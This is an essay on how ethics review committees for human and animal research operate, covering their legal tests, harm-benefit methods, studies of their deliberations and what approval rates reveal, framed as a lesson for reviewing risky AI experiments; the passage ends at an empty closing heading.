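# How well research review committees work in practice, and what review of risky AI experiments can take from them

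## What the committees are and what they are asked to decide

A research review committee is a group of people who must approve an experiment before it starts. Human research ethics boards review studies on people. They are called institutional review boards (IRBs) in United States law and usually research ethics committees elsewhere. Animal care committees review studies on animals and are called institutional animal care and use committees (IACUCs) in the United States. Members of both kinds of committee usually belong to the same university, hospital or company as the researchers. They read the protocol, which is the written plan of the experiment, and decide whether the experiment may go ahead and on what terms. Some experiments on AI systems could now harm people who have no part in them, and a similar committee is one option for deciding which of those experiments to allow. How good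 an option it is depends on how well the existing committees do their work, and we can't judge that without knowing what the law requires them to do.

The committees grew out of scandals. In 1932 the US Public Health Service began a study with the Tuskegee Institute to record the natural course of syphilis, and enrolled hundreds of African American men with and without the disease. Penicillin was the standard treatment by 1943, but the infected men were not offered it until the Associated Press exposed the study in 1972, according to *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. In 1974 the National Research Act required institutions that sought federal health money for research on people to set up review boards. The Act also created a commission, whose Belmont Report of 1979 named respect for persons, beneficence and justice as the basic principles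 of such research. In 1985 Congress and the Public Health Service made animal care committees compulsory after exposés of abuse at several prominent laboratories with federal funding, according to *Analysis of Animal Research Ethics Committee Membership at American Institutions* (Hansen, Goodman and Chandna, 2012).

### A protocol on people

Suppose a university team wants to test an experimental painkiller on volunteers. Whether a board must review the plan depends on who pays and what the product is. The main US regulation, the Common Rule, covers research on people that a federal agency conducts, funds or has brought under its authority. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies a similar rule to trials of the drugs and devices it regulates, whoever pays, so the painkiller trial needs a board's review. Other research can fall outside both rules. GAO gives the example of a privately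 funded study of a new surgical technique. A board may still review such work, but federal law does not require it.

The team submits the protocol with its consent form, and someone first has to decide what level of review it needs, if any. The current US Common Rule exempts some research, including harmless tests in which people play an online game or decide how to divide a small sum of cash, if the data meet certain privacy conditions. Federal guidance advises institutions not to let investigators decide that their own studies are exempt.

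Studies that carry no more than "minimal risk" can go to a single reviewer. HHS's *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021), the health department's printed edition of the rule, defines minimal risk as harm or discomfort no more likely and no greater than what people meet in daily life or in a routine physical or psychological examination. This "expedited" route is open only to kinds of research on a published federal list, to minor changes in studies that already have approval, and to a few exempt studies that need a limited check. The chair, or an experienced member the chair picks, reads the protocol and may approve it or require changes, but only a meeting of the board can reject it.

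A study of an experimental drug goes to the full board. A majority of the members must attend, including at least one whose main concerns are nonscientific, and the study passes if a majority of those present vote for it. A member with a conflicting interest may supply information but takes no other part in the review. Outside specialists may advise but not vote. The board can approve the study, refuse it, or make approval conditional on changes, such as a lower dose or a plainer account of the side effects in the consent form. It must send its decision in writing, and if it refuses, it must give its reasons and let the investigator reply. University officials can block a study the board has approved, but they cannot authorise one it has not approved.

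### A protocol on animals

Before any volunteer took the painkiller, the team would probably have tried it on animals, such as rabbits recovering from an operation. The application for that experiment must give the species and approximate number of animals, explain why the work needs animals and why it needs these animals in particular, describe everything the researchers will do to them, and name the drugs that will limit their pain and any method of killing. The eCFR's *Institutional Animal Care and Use Committee (IACUC)* section, which sets the rules under the Animal Welfare Act, also requires the investigator to describe in writing how they searched for alternatives to painful procedures and to give an assurance that the experiment does not needlessly repeat earlier work. A veterinarian must help plan any procedure that may cause more than slight or momentary pain.

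Every committee member then receives a list of the pending proposals, and any member can require the full committee to review one. If nobody does, the chair assigns the proposal to at least one qualified member, who may approve it, require changes or send it to the full committee. As in the review of human research, a reviewer acting alone cannot reject a proposal. OLAW, the federal Office of Laboratory Animal Welfare, also allows an alternate member to review the proposal when no qualified regular member is available.

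A human research board may use its short route only for low-risk studies and small amendments. The short route for animal research has no limit on pain, so one person can approve a severe experiment if no colleague asks for a meeting. *Institutional animal care and use committees and the challenges of evaluating animal research proposals* (Pippin, Bailey, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports that most US institutions now allow approval by a single member. Several of its authors work for the Physicians Committee for Responsible Medicine, which campaigns against animal experiments, but a claim about formal procedure leaves little room for bias. The claim doesn't show how often institutions use this route for their most painful experiments.

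If the rabbit experiment goes to the full committee, a majority of the members must be present and a majority of those present must vote for it. As with human boards, the committee must give written reasons for a refusal, and officials may overrule an approval but not a refusal. In both systems, then, only approval can be quick. This protects researchers from a single hostile reviewer, but it also means that a reviewer with doubts must make work for colleagues before the committee can refuse.

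### Who must sit on them

Two federal regimes govern American animal committees, the Animal Welfare Act and NIH's *Public Health Service Policy on Humane Care and Use of Laboratory Animals* (2015). The NIH policy applies to any live vertebrate in work that the Public Health Service conducts or funds. Many institutions are subject to both regimes. Their minimum requirements compare with those for boards that review human research as follows.

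| | Human board, Common Rule | Animal committee, Animal Welfare Act | Animal committee, Public Health Service policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest permitted size | Five | Three | Five |
| Technical members | One person with mainly scientific concerns | One veterinarian | One veterinarian and one scientist experienced in animal research |
| Nonscientist | One | None required | One |
| Member with no other tie to the institution | One | One | One |

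These minimum requirements are low. The Public Health Service policy lets one person count as both the nonscientist and the unaffiliated member, and the membership section of the Common Rule does not forbid this either. A committee of twenty can therefore comply with only one outsider. If a committee has more than three members, however, the Animal Welfare Act allows no more than three from any one administrative unit. The institution's chief executive appoints every member of an animal committee, including the outsider.

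The 1985 amendments to the U.S. Animal Welfare Act require committee members to "represent society's concerns regarding the welfare of animal subjects", and the outside member is specifically meant to speak for the community's interest in the proper treatment of animals. The same statute makes it a crime for any member to release the facility's confidential information, including its trade secrets and processes. The penalty is up to a year in prison, or up to three years if the breach is wilful. An outside member who believes the committee has approved something wrong may therefore not be able to lawfully tell the community much about it.

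The European Union's *Directive 2010/63/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2010) instead leaves the decision to a "competent authority" in each member state, often supported by review committees. Its article on project evaluation requires the authority to consider expertise in the relevant science, experimental design (with statistics where appropriate), veterinary practice and animal husbandry, but it reserves no seats. The evaluation must be impartial, and the authority may draw on the opinions of independent parties. The authority has 40 working days to decide and can extend this once, by up to 15 working days, for complex projects.

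### The legal tests

A human board may approve a study only if the study meets every condition on a list. The researchers must minimise the risks, select subjects fairly, seek and document informed consent unless the board may waive it, and, where appropriate, monitor the data for safety and protect privacy. Subjects who are open to coercion, such as prisoners or children, need extra safeguards. The condition that matters most here is that, under the eCFR text, risks to subjects must be "reasonable in relation to anticipated benefits, if any, to subjects", and to the importance of the knowledge the study can reasonably be expected to yield. The regulation gives no scale or formula for weighing these, so committees have had to find their own methods.

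The regulation then narrows the test considerably. Boards should not count among the risks "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy. This exclusion can be defended, since without it a board could veto a study of welfare payments because its members disliked the reforms that the findings might support. But it is lopsided, because boards count the importance of the knowledge in a study's favour and disregard the harm that somebody might later do with it. This matters little for most medical research, but a great deal for research whose main danger lies in what others could do with the results.

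The balance also leaves out bystanders. The board weighs risks to subjects, and HHS defines a human subject as a living individual about whom the investigator obtains information or biological samples through intervention or interaction, or whose identifiable private information or samples the investigator uses. On that wording, someone an experiment harms but does not study is not a subject. Boards must have procedures for reporting unanticipated problems that involve risks "to subjects or others", so the regulation covers outsiders once a problem has arisen, but the test for approval does not mention them.

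The European directive contains the most explicit test of the three. Article 38 requires every project evaluation to include a harm-benefit analysis. The authority must assess whether the expected outcome justifies the animals' suffering, pain and distress, "taking into account ethical considerations", and whether it may ultimately benefit people, animals or the environment. The authority must also classify how severe the procedures are and check that the researchers have replaced animals, reduced their number and refined the methods where possible. The applicant must write a summary for lay readers that includes the predicted harms and benefits, and the member state must submit it for publication (a few routine projects can be exempted). Anyone can then read the predictions on which the approval was based, except for confidential details.

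American animal committees have no such instruction. The eCFR lists eleven requirements for an experiment, covering matters like pain relief, alternatives, duplication, housing, surgery and staff training. None requires that the benefit justify the harm. An investigator who gives a scientific reason in writing may even withhold painkillers for as long as is necessary for the experiment. Pippin and colleagues point out that investigators must consider alternatives to painful procedures but need not use them, and that committees need not verify the assurance about duplication.

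The closest American wording to a benefit test is in a set of government principles that NIH reprints with its policy. Under Principle II, animal procedures should be designed and performed "with due consideration of their relevance" to health, knowledge or the good of society. Another principle is that a review group, such as an animal care committee, should consider Principle II when it decides on exceptions to the rest. A committee can cite these principles if it wants to ask whether an experiment is worth its harm, but it can meet all eleven requirements without asking.

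In the 1985 amendments, Congress also barred the Secretary of Agriculture, with narrow exceptions, from making rules about the design of actual research. The regulation that followed gives committees no general power "to prescribe methods or set standards for the design, performance, or conduct" of experiments. This restriction matters when a committee considers a study's benefit. If the rabbit study uses too few animals to detect whether the painkiller works, it will cause suffering and produce no knowledge, and only someone who examines the design can foresee that. Boards that review human research have a clearer basis for examining design, because their duty to minimise risk refers to "sound research design".

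Many American animal committees therefore take the decision to do the experiment largely as given and ask how to make it hurt less, rather than fully weighing harm against benefit. Volunteers who dislike the risks of a drug trial can protect themselves by declining to join, whereas a rabbit cannot refuse and depends mostly on the committee. It is odd, then, that the volunteers' board is the one with a legal duty to compare risk with benefit. People outside an experiment who might suffer from it are closer to the rabbit's position, since nobody asks for their consent either.

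### What counts as working well

To work well, a committee has to read protocols closely enough to catch bad ones. It is rubber-stamping when it approves them without scrutiny that could have changed the decision. It is captured when it serves the interests of the researchers it reviews, or of its host institution, instead of those it should protect. Either failing can occur without the other. An overworked independent board may rubber-stamp protocols for lack of time, while a captured board may read every page carefully, looking for anything that could embarrass the university.

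Evidence that a board scrutinises research badly is often poor evidence that it has a motive to be lenient, and vice versa. In 2009 GAO reported on an undercover test of three independent boards, which have no tie to any organisation that conducts or sponsors research. One of the three approved a protocol for a medical device that GAO had made up. That is strong evidence of bad scrutiny at that board, which later closed, but it doesn't establish the motive. Some policymakers suspect that boards which earn more by reviewing more have a reason to be lenient. A high approval rate is even weaker evidence, because a committee can approve nearly everything after making the researchers fix it.

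Committees should also be consistent. If two competent committees would reach different verdicts on the painkiller trial, the volunteers' protection depends on where the investigator happens to work. Even a careful, independent and consistent committee could turn out not to be worth having, since review takes up researchers' time and delays beneficial studies. It would be most useful to know how much harm the committees prevent and how much they burden research. GAO found in 2023 that the two federal agencies that oversee boards for human research had not assessed how effectively the boards protect subjects; their inspectors check whether boards follow the regulations. Nobody had validated a measure of effectiveness, and because boards are only one of several protections, it is hard to tell which of them was responsible when nothing goes wrong. A research group at the University of Pennsylvania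 that studies ethics oversight describes the same imbalance in the academic literature, where the burdens of review are well documented and its benefits are not, partly because it is easier to record an injury than to show that a board prevented one.

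## How committees weigh harm against benefit

The Common Rule and the European directive both require committees to compare harm with benefit, but neither specifies how. Scientists have proposed several methods for animal research. The best known is a diagram by Patrick Bateson, who studied animal behaviour at Cambridge and was secretary of his professional society's ethical committee.

### Bateson's cube

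Bateson (1986), in *When to experiment on animals*, compared the decision to buying shoes. A buyer has a highest price and a lowest acceptable quality, but these limits depend on each other, because someone paying more expects a better shoe. Bateson thought that, similarly, people should tolerate much less suffering in an experiment if the work is unimportant. This can be drawn as a square with suffering along one side and research quality along the other, and a line separating the experiments to allow from the ones to refuse.

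Many people who would accept some animal discomfort for a medical advance would not accept it for good science alone, and nobody can promise that good science will lead to a treatment. Bateson therefore turned the square into a cube by adding a third axis, the probability that the work will produce medically important results. Part of the cube is solid and part is clear, and an experiment that falls in the solid part should not go ahead. In a later version he replaced the quality axis with "importance of research", which covers both quality and conceptual advances with no clinical use.

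Bateson put no numbers on the axes. He thought experts could broadly agree on what counts as low, intermediate or high suffering for a given species, and he trusted the committees that award research grants to judge quality. Numbers make the method easier to follow, though, so suppose a committee is reviewing an experiment that tests a new painkiller on rabbits after an operation. It scores the suffering at 4 out of 10 and the quality of the research at 8 out of 10. It approves an experiment if the quality score, multiplied by the probability of a medically useful result, is at least as large as the suffering score. The rabbit experiment therefore needs at least a 4/8, or 50%, chance of a medically useful result.

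One member puts the probability that a rabbit study will lead to a better painkiller at 55%, which gives 8 × 0.55 = 4.4, and the experiment passes. Another puts it at 45%, which gives 3.6, and it fails. Nobody can estimate this probability to within ten percentage points, so the verdict depends on a difference that neither member could defend. If the other two scores were different, both estimates could lead to the same verdict.

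| Version of the rabbit experiment | Suffering | Quality | Probability needed | Verdict at 45% | Verdict at 55% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As submitted | 4 | 8 | 50% | Refuse | Approve |
| With better pain relief after the operation | 3 | 8 | 38% | Approve | Approve |
| With too few rabbits to give a clear result | 4 | 5 | 80% | Refuse | Refuse |

Any rule that divides the cube in two must have a tipping point, though a different formula would put it somewhere else. Members who can't agree about the benefit can often still decide the case by reducing the experiment's harm or checking whether its design is sound.

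### Tables, classes and thresholds

In 2016 a working group of the American and European associations for laboratory animal science, AALAS and FELASA, published a fuller scheme, in which the committee fills in two tables (Laber, Newcomer and colleagues, *Recommendations for Addressing Harm–Benefit Analysis and Implementation in Ethical Evaluation*). The first table begins with the harms, sorted by the "five freedoms", a checklist from farm animal welfare: freedom from hunger and thirst; from discomfort; from pain, injury and disease; from fear and distress; and freedom to behave normally. The second begins with the expected benefits to health, knowledge or safety.

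The committee then works through 13 factors that can increase or reduce the harms, such as the species, the number of animals, the duration of the harm and the skill of the staff. Having to live alone after surgery makes the harm to the rabbits worse, while an interesting pen and regular human contact reduce it. The committee gives each factor a colour from white to crimson. The benefit table has eight factors, including the importance of the outcome, the likelihood of success, the quality of the design and the plans for publishing the results. Members consider the two tables together, then approve the proposal, reject it or ask for changes, preferably by consensus.

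The working group chose shades of red because green might suggest that an experiment raises no ethical concern. It preferred colours to numbers because members might be tempted to decide by calculation. A single factor can rightly settle a case, and a total score would hide that factor. But the group gives no rule for the last step, in which members must weigh a harm rated crimson against a strong benefit.

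Because all this takes time, Laber and colleagues also offer a shortcut that sorts experiments by whether their harm and benefit are high or low. An experiment with low harm and high benefit passes easily, and one with high harm and low benefit very likely fails. They suspect that most experiments fall in between, with uncertain benefit and harm that is not severe, and they suggest that committees may sometimes reduce or waive the analysis for these. This is a large concession, because uncertainty about the benefit is a reason to do the analysis.

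Both methods need some measure of suffering. The European directive sorts procedures into classes. A mild procedure causes at most short-term mild pain, suffering or distress. A moderate one causes short-term moderate pain or long-lasting mild pain, and a severe one causes severe pain or long-lasting moderate pain. A separate class, "non-recovery", covers animals that stay under general anaesthesia throughout and never wake. The US Department of Agriculture instead classifies experiments by whether the animal feels pain or distress and whether drugs relieve it, according to the working group's survey of existing methods (Brønstad, Newcomer and colleagues, 2016, *Current concepts of Harm–Benefit Analysis of Animal Experiments*). Its worst category is for experiments in which researchers withhold relief for scientific reasons. Moderate pain without relief can therefore rank as worse than major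 surgery with good painkillers. Neither classification settles whether it is worse to hurt ten rabbits badly or a hundred slightly.

US boards that review research on people first decide whether a study poses no more than "minimal risk", the threshold for expedited review. Expected benefit doesn't affect this decision, so a pointless questionnaire and a valuable one can both qualify. Boards also disagree about which studies pose only minimal risk.

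### What members talk about

Silverman and colleagues recorded animal care committees at 10 US institutions while they discussed 87 protocols. *Tough decisions about protocol review* (2017), a letter to the journal *Lab Animal* co-written by officials of the two federal bodies that oversee these committees, reproduces some of the counts. Members mentioned pain or distress 816 times, or 9.4 times per protocol. They asked 43 times whether the scientific or clinical benefit justified using animals, about once for every two protocols. They brought up alternatives to live animals 29 times, about once for every three protocols. Scientists, veterinarians and outside members raised the most common topics in nearly the same order.

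These are counts of mentions, and members may not have mentioned a topic because the application form had already satisfied them. The letter gives a less comfortable explanation, which is that members prefer questions with objective answers, such as the choice of anaesthetic. It also cites unpublished data from Silverman's group, in which the neglected topics were the ones that other members were most likely to take up once a lead reviewer had mentioned them. Members may therefore be reluctant to raise these topics first, although the same pattern would appear if lead reviewers mentioned benefit mainly when it was in doubt. A chair could test for this reluctance by asking every lead reviewer to begin with the benefit.

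American law does not require animal committees to weigh harm against benefit, so perhaps these members were just following the law. Canada is a better test because its national policy does call for this assessment. For *Decisions about the Use of Animals in Research*, Schuppli (2011) interviewed 28 members of four university committees in western Canada in 2001 and 2002, after serving on one of the committees herself. Half said they tried to weigh harms against benefits, but they meant different things by it. Seven wanted evidence that the benefit outweighed the harm. Two would accept any harm if the research had some potential benefit to people, and five thought the question mattered only in extreme cases. Other members relied on a "gut feel" or imagined themselves as the animal.

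Twenty-three of the 28 members Schuppli interviewed also took approval by a funding agency's scientific reviewers as assurance that the research was justified, which left the committee to reduce the harm. Nine of those who said they weighed harms and benefits accepted the funder's approval without weighing any further. One community member pointed out that funders' reviewers judge the science but not whether it is worth the pain, so if the committee doesn't ask, nobody will. A scientist added that some agencies fund whole programmes and may never examine the individual experiment. Schuppli studied only a few committees, more than twenty years ago, and what members say in an interview may differ from what they do in a meeting. But her findings fit the American recordings well, and they suggest that a duty to weigh benefit does not by itself make committees do it.

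The funders' reviewers at least know the field. Pippin and colleagues point out in a literature review that US law does not require committee members to have expertise in the research they judge. No committee could cover every field, so some reliance on outsiders is unavoidable, but an expert group set up by the European Commission has warned reviewers against too much of it. According to *Reviewing the Review*, a pilot study of Swedish committees, the group said reviewers should not automatically assume that claims of scientific benefit are correct, and should be prepared to reject badly designed projects. Many committees seem to fall short of that standard. *How animal ethics committees make decisions* (Milford, De Clercq and colleagues, 2025) searched for empirical studies published since late 2012 and found only twelve. These revealed deficits in how committees weigh harms and benefits,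 or in how they assess whether researchers could replace animals, use fewer or hurt them less.

Boards that review research on people have a clear legal duty to compare risk with benefit, but they also often omit the comparison. In *How closely do institutional review boards follow the common rule?*, Lidz, Appelbaum and colleagues (2012) studied 104 reviews. They recorded 20 board meetings at 10 leading academic medical centres between 2006 and 2009 and checked the discussions against the criteria in the regulation. The boards discussed informed consent in 102 of the reviews, and in 92 they questioned the consent arrangements or asked for changes. Half of the reviews included no comparison of risks and benefits, according to the summary in *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science*. Among studies with more than minimal risk, 21% of reviews did not address ways to reduce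 the risk.

In Relias Media's *Recordings of IRB meetings show gaps in discussions*, Lidz calls the discussions thoughtful and serious but says they sometimes don't cover everything. He suggests that staff could check things like consent forms so the meeting can focus on safety and risk. Recordings don't capture what reviewers settled before the meeting, or a member's private comparison of risk with benefit before voting. But if a member doesn't state that comparison, the rest of the board can't correct it.

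Reviewers can find a definite fault in a consent form or in the use of anaesthetics, and researchers can fix it quickly, but doubts about a study's benefit are less definite and harder to resolve. This probably explains more of the pattern than indifference does, since the animal committees were plainly concerned about pain.

### Whether anyone checks the science

If committees leave others to judge the benefit, those others need to have checked that the experiment will give reliable results. *Authorization of Animal Experiments Is Based on Confidence Rather than Evidence* (Vogt, Reichlin and colleagues, 2016) examined what the Swiss authorities knew about the reliability of experiments when they approved them. Swiss law requires the authorities to weigh the harm to the animals against the expected gain in knowledge. The federal veterinary office gave the researchers access to its archive.

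Researchers read 1,277 approved applications for animal experiments from 2008, 2010 and 2012 and looked for seven standard protections against bias. These include assigning animals to groups at random, "blinding" (the person who measures the results does not know which animals had the treatment) and calculating in advance how many animals the experiment needs. About 13% of the applications mentioned random assignment, 8% a calculation of sample size and 3% blinding. The most common item, a statement of the main outcome to be measured, appeared in 18%. More than half of the applications (711) mentioned none of the seven. Applications for more severe experiments did not show more rigour than the others, although greater harm to animals needs more justification.

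Researchers may randomise their animals without saying so on a form. A separate survey of Swiss animal researchers by the same group partly supports this, since it found that published papers tend to understate how often researchers take these precautions, though it also found considerable room for improvement. The application form had questions about only three of the seven protections, including the sample size calculation, but the authorities approved applications that left them out. Vogt and colleagues also scored generously, counting a protection as present if the applicant mentioned it for any one experiment in the application. The sample contained only approved applications, so it can't show whether the authorities turned down worse ones. But it does show that they usually approved experiments without written evidence on a point that their own legal test depends on.

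The group then compared 50 of the applications with papers from the same research. Reporting rates were only slightly higher in the papers, and none reported a sample size calculation, so journals had not insisted on the missing information either. Applications with more protections had a weak tendency to lead to papers with more (a rank correlation of 0.34). Pippin and colleagues argue that funders and journals should stop treating a committee's approval as evidence of ethical standards beyond the legal minimum. Together with Schuppli's interviews, this suggests that the trust is circular, with the committee relying on the funder to have judged the value of the work, and funders and journals relying on the committee to have judged its ethics. Much private research never goes through a funder's scientific review.

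Committees are often badly equipped to judge scientific rigour. A survey of members of US animal research committees found that 81% of committees had no statistician and 38% of institutions gave no training in scientific rigour, according to *Considering research reproducibility in harm-benefit analysis*, an announcement from NC3Rs, the British centre that promotes alternatives to animal experiments.

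Boards for human research have a similar gap in their written procedures. *IRBs Inconsistently Assess Scientific Merit* (Kusterbeck, 2025) describes a study by Shum, Wilkes and colleagues of the procedures and other guidance of 36 US boards. Nearly all the boards' materials covered basics such as study design, but only 53% covered ways to reduce bias and 10% covered confounders, outside factors that can make a treatment look effective when it isn't. Wilkes concludes that "frequently, no one is examining the science" of a proposed trial. That goes further than his evidence, because a board can examine a design without a written instruction to do so. Lidz's group found that boards often asked for changes to research designs. Kusterbeck also describes a board at a smaller institution whose scientific reviewers knew that earlier studies of a painkiller for shoulder surgery had found no significant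 difference. The board postponed its vote on a new trial of the drug until the investigator had explained what it would add. A board with nobody who knew the earlier studies might well have approved the trial.

### Judging experiments after the fact

*Retrospective harm benefit analysis of pre-clinical animal research for six treatment interventions* (Pound and Nicol, 2018) applied Bateson's cube to completed experiments. It covered 212 animal studies, published between 1967 and 2005, that used about 27,000 animals to test six treatments whose effects in people are now known. A panel of six animal welfare specialists rated the animals' suffering. To judge the benefit, Pound and Nicol asked whether the animal results agreed with the results in patients and whether doctors now use the treatment. They judged the studies' importance by how often other papers cited them and by the quality of their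 methods, which an earlier review had rated poor for all six treatments.

Fewer than 7% of the studies fell in the clear part of the cube. These tested bisphosphonates, which are drugs for osteoporosis, and caused only moderate suffering. The worst cases were corticosteroids for brain injury and the stroke drug tirilazad. Both treatments helped animals, in experiments that the panel mostly rated severe, but made patients more likely to die.

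The 7% figure depends heavily on how strictly a committee reads the cube. Almost half of the studies (97) tested clot-dissolving drugs for stroke, which work in animals and people and are given to certain patients. Pound and Nicol rated their benefit medium to high but failed all of them because the suffering was severe. If a committee accepted severe suffering for an effective stroke treatment, and forgave the poor methods, about half of the 212 studies would pass. Another 56 studies tested steroids that help premature babies breathe. Their benefit was high, and some caused only moderate suffering, but even those failed because their importance was rated "low". This was partly because the steroid studies averaged 44 citations, against 50 for all the studies. The stroke studies averaged 55 and were rated "medium". With a few more citations each, the steroid studies that caused moderate suffering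 would have had the same three ratings as the bisphosphonate studies that passed. The invented rabbits had the same problem, but here it affected verdicts on real studies.

Pound and Nicol acknowledge other limits. The six treatments were not a random sample. The panel had to rate some procedures as severe because the papers did not mention painkillers, which the researchers may have used. Most of the studies came from places where no law then required a harm-benefit analysis, so the result does not show how well committees perform when they try to do one. Hindsight is also a hard standard, because a drug that was reasonable to test can still fail. The low pass rate is therefore weak evidence that committees chose badly. The poor methods are stronger evidence, because a reviewer could have seen them before the experiments began.

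### Whether harm and benefit fit on one scale

Some critics think harm-benefit analysis is misconceived. Economists can express costs and benefits in money, but Brønstad and colleagues note that the harms and benefits of an animal experiment have no common unit. The animal also suffers the pain, while somebody else may get the cure. Scoring systems can hide these problems. If the committee in the rabbit example had used a slightly different scale that scored the same pain 5 instead of 4, the experiment would have needed a 63% chance of success instead of 50%. Drawing on years as head of an animal care committee in Israel, Gutfreund argues in *Harm-Benefit Analysis May Not Be the Best Approach* (2020) that the analysis can lead to decisions that are bad for research and for animal welfare. He wants policymakers to replace it with a more practical guideline.

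Defenders can reply that a committee doesn't need a common unit for pain and knowledge, because it can rank proposals and give its reasons in writing. If it has approved the rabbit experiment, it can't consistently refuse a second proposal that causes less suffering, has a better design and is just as likely to help patients, unless it finds some further difference between them. David Mellor, a specialist in animal welfare, built a scheme on this principle that grades harm by letter, from O through A, B and C to X, so that nobody can do arithmetic with the grades. Indirect benefits, such as income for an industry, can help to justify only the mildest harms, and anything worse needs a direct benefit such as medical knowledge.

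Ranking doesn't settle the choice when one proposal has both greater expected harm and greater expected benefit than another. Members then have to use their judgement, and their written reasons matter because a later committee can use them to check whether it is treating similar cases alike. After the experiment, someone can also compare the forecast with the result, as European law requires for severe procedures. Three of the scientists Schuppli interviewed already compared new protocols with old ones informally. Seven people in her sample thought some suffering was unacceptable whatever the benefit, and a committee can accommodate them by setting a limit on suffering. No method of approving animal experiments can accommodate someone who believes that people have no right to use animals at all.

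The reply is a convincing defence of structured judgement, but it depends on members knowing enough about each proposal to rank it. The evidence from Switzerland suggests they often don't, and better weighing won't make up for that. A simple partial remedy is to send incomplete forms back. The Swiss form already had questions about three of the seven protections against bias, so the authorities could have learned much more about the experiments this way.

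## How often committees refuse a study

Committees rarely refuse a study outright. The exact rate is hard to determine because many official figures count approved studies but leave out refused ones.

Sweden has required ethics committees to review animal experiments since 1979. *The refining influence of ethics committees on animal experimentation in Sweden* (Hagelin et al., 2003) examined the minutes of meetings held between 1989 and 2000 and found 3,607 cases in which a committee had asked for changes. The committees approved 18.1% of applications only after changes. If each case was one application, the committees received about 20,000.

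In Germany the states decide on animal experiments. When members of the Bundestag, the federal parliament, asked how many projects the authorities had approved in 2024 and 2025, the federal government replied that it had no information on individual projects. The campaign group Ärzte gegen Tierversuche reports in its *ÄgT-Journal 2/2026* (2026) that authorities still approve more than 99% of animal experiments. The group wants to end such experiments, so it has a reason to present approval as automatic, and figures from a single state can't easily confirm or refute its claim. Thuringia received 63 applications of the main type in both 2023 and 2024, according to the Thüringer Landtag's *Fragen zu Tierversuchen und tierversuchsfreien Methoden in Thüringen*. If the true refusal rate is 1%, a state of that size will refuse, on average, one application about every year and a half.

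Even when an office publishes both applications and approvals, the refusal rate can be unclear. *IACUC Metrics*, from Washington University in St. Louis, lists 2,082 submissions that the animal care committee's office processed in the 2026 fiscal year, and 1,884 approvals. The committee may have refused the other 198, but researchers may have withdrawn some, and others may have been waiting for a decision when the year ended. The refusal rate could therefore be anywhere from zero to nearly 10%. Most of the approvals weren't for new experiments, since the university lists only 707 approved protocols. Many of the rest were presumably amendments to studies that the committee had already approved. A committee has less reason to refuse those, so they probably raise the approval rate.

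The Swiss figures do not include the number of applications, so they cannot show how often the authorities refuse one. BLV's *Tierversuchsstatistik 2024* (2025), the federal veterinary office's annual report, counts 588 new licences, excluding renewals. Of these, 353 were for experiments in the two most harmful of four severity classes. The total was 28 higher than the year before, but this could be because the authorities had become more lenient or because they had received more applications.

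The Health Research Authority's *New report shows levels of public involvement in health and social care* (2026) counts 3,801 studies on people in the UK that received a favourable opinion from an ethics committee in 2025. The agency's *Research applications in the UK reviewed faster than ever in 2025* counts 837 drug trials that received a "final opinion" through a joint review with the medicines regulator. A final opinion can be unfavourable, so this figure, unlike the first, may include refusals. The agency reports ethics opinions separately from its overall approval because ethics review is only one part of that approval (Health Research Authority, *Research Ethics Committee review*).

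| Country and subjects | Period | What the figure counts | Approved | Approved only after changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden, animals (Hagelin and colleagues) | 1989–2000 | Applications received, probably about 20,000 | – | 18.1% |
| US, animals, one university (WashU) | Fiscal 2026 | 2,082 submissions processed | 90.5% | – |
| Germany, animals (Ärzte gegen Tierversuche, a campaign group) | Reported in 2026 | Animal experiments | Over 99% | – |
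| Switzerland, animals (BLV) | 2024 | 588 new licences | – | – |
| UK, people (Health Research Authority) | 2025 | 3,801 favourable opinions | – | – |

A dash means that the figures don't yield a rate. None of the figures yields a refusal rate, and subtracting the approval rate from 100% to get one would be a mistake, because that would count every withdrawn or unfinished application as a refusal.

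### What committees ask researchers to change

Most changes the Swedish committees requested were refinements, which make an experiment less harmful to the animals. According to Hagelin and colleagues, the most common requests were for a better project design, a different method of killing, or better housing and care. Requests about anaesthesia and about the choice of licensed supervisor became relatively more common over the period.

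Such changes can make a refusal unnecessary. In the invented rabbit experiment, the two members disagreed, but both would approve the study with better pain relief. The Swedish categories don't show how much each change mattered, though. A new method of killing could spare every animal in the study a painful death, while naming a different supervisor may only correct the paperwork.

Boards that review research on people concentrate on consent, as the recordings by Lidz's group showed, and often ask for changes. In *The effects of local review on informed consent documents*, Burman, Breese, Weis and colleagues (2003) compared the central consent forms for two tuberculosis studies with the versions that local boards had edited. Most of the edits changed the wording without changing the meaning. The forms became harder to read on average, and some edits introduced errors.

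The result shows that the number of changes a board requests is a poor measure of how well it protects people. It doesn't show that boards generally waste their time on consent forms, because it covers only two studies, and the local boards were editing forms that others had already prepared carefully, which left less to improve than in a researcher's first draft.

### Why a high approval rate proves little

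Suppose the researchers at a university plan 1,000 studies, of which 100 are unacceptable. They never submit 60 of those 100, because they expect the board to object. The board fixes another 30 by asking for changes, refuses 2, and approves 8 by mistake. It therefore approves 938 of the 940 studies it receives, or 99.8%, even though having a board stopped or fixed 92 of the 100 unacceptable studies.

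A board that reads nothing would approve all 940 studies. Its 100% approval rate would be almost the same as the careful board's, but it would let through 40 bad studies instead of 8. A third board might read only the consent forms and ask for new wording in 300 studies, without noticing anything wrong with the 40 bad ones.

| | Careful board | Board that reads nothing | Board that edits only wording |
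|---|---|---|---|
| Studies submitted | 940 | 940 | 940 |
| Returned for changes | 30 | 0 | 300 |
| Refused | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Approval rate | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Bad studies that go ahead | 8 | 40 | 40 |

The board that edits wording looks the busiest but protects nobody. The board that reads nothing would probably do more damage over time, because researchers who noticed might also submit the other 60 bad studies. All 100 would then go ahead, and the approval rate would still be 100%.

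However, committees may not deserve credit for stopping all 60 of the studies that nobody submitted. Some researchers would have dropped a dangerous plan anyway, out of conscience or because no funder would pay for it. If that was true of all 60, the careful board prevented 32 bad studies rather than 92. The example also assumes that one plan in ten is unacceptable. If the real share is one in a hundred, even a careful board spends nearly all its time on studies that didn't need review.

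Refusals are also too rare for us to learn much about a single committee from them. If a committee refuses 2 studies in 940 on average and reviews 100 a year, it has about an 81% chance of refusing none in any given year. A low approval rate would be hard to interpret too, because it could mean that the committee is strict, the applicants are careless, or the office counts every returned form as a refusal. So the German campaigners' 99% approval figure, even if exactly right, doesn't show that committees are rubber-stamping studies.

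### What would tell a careful committee from a careless one

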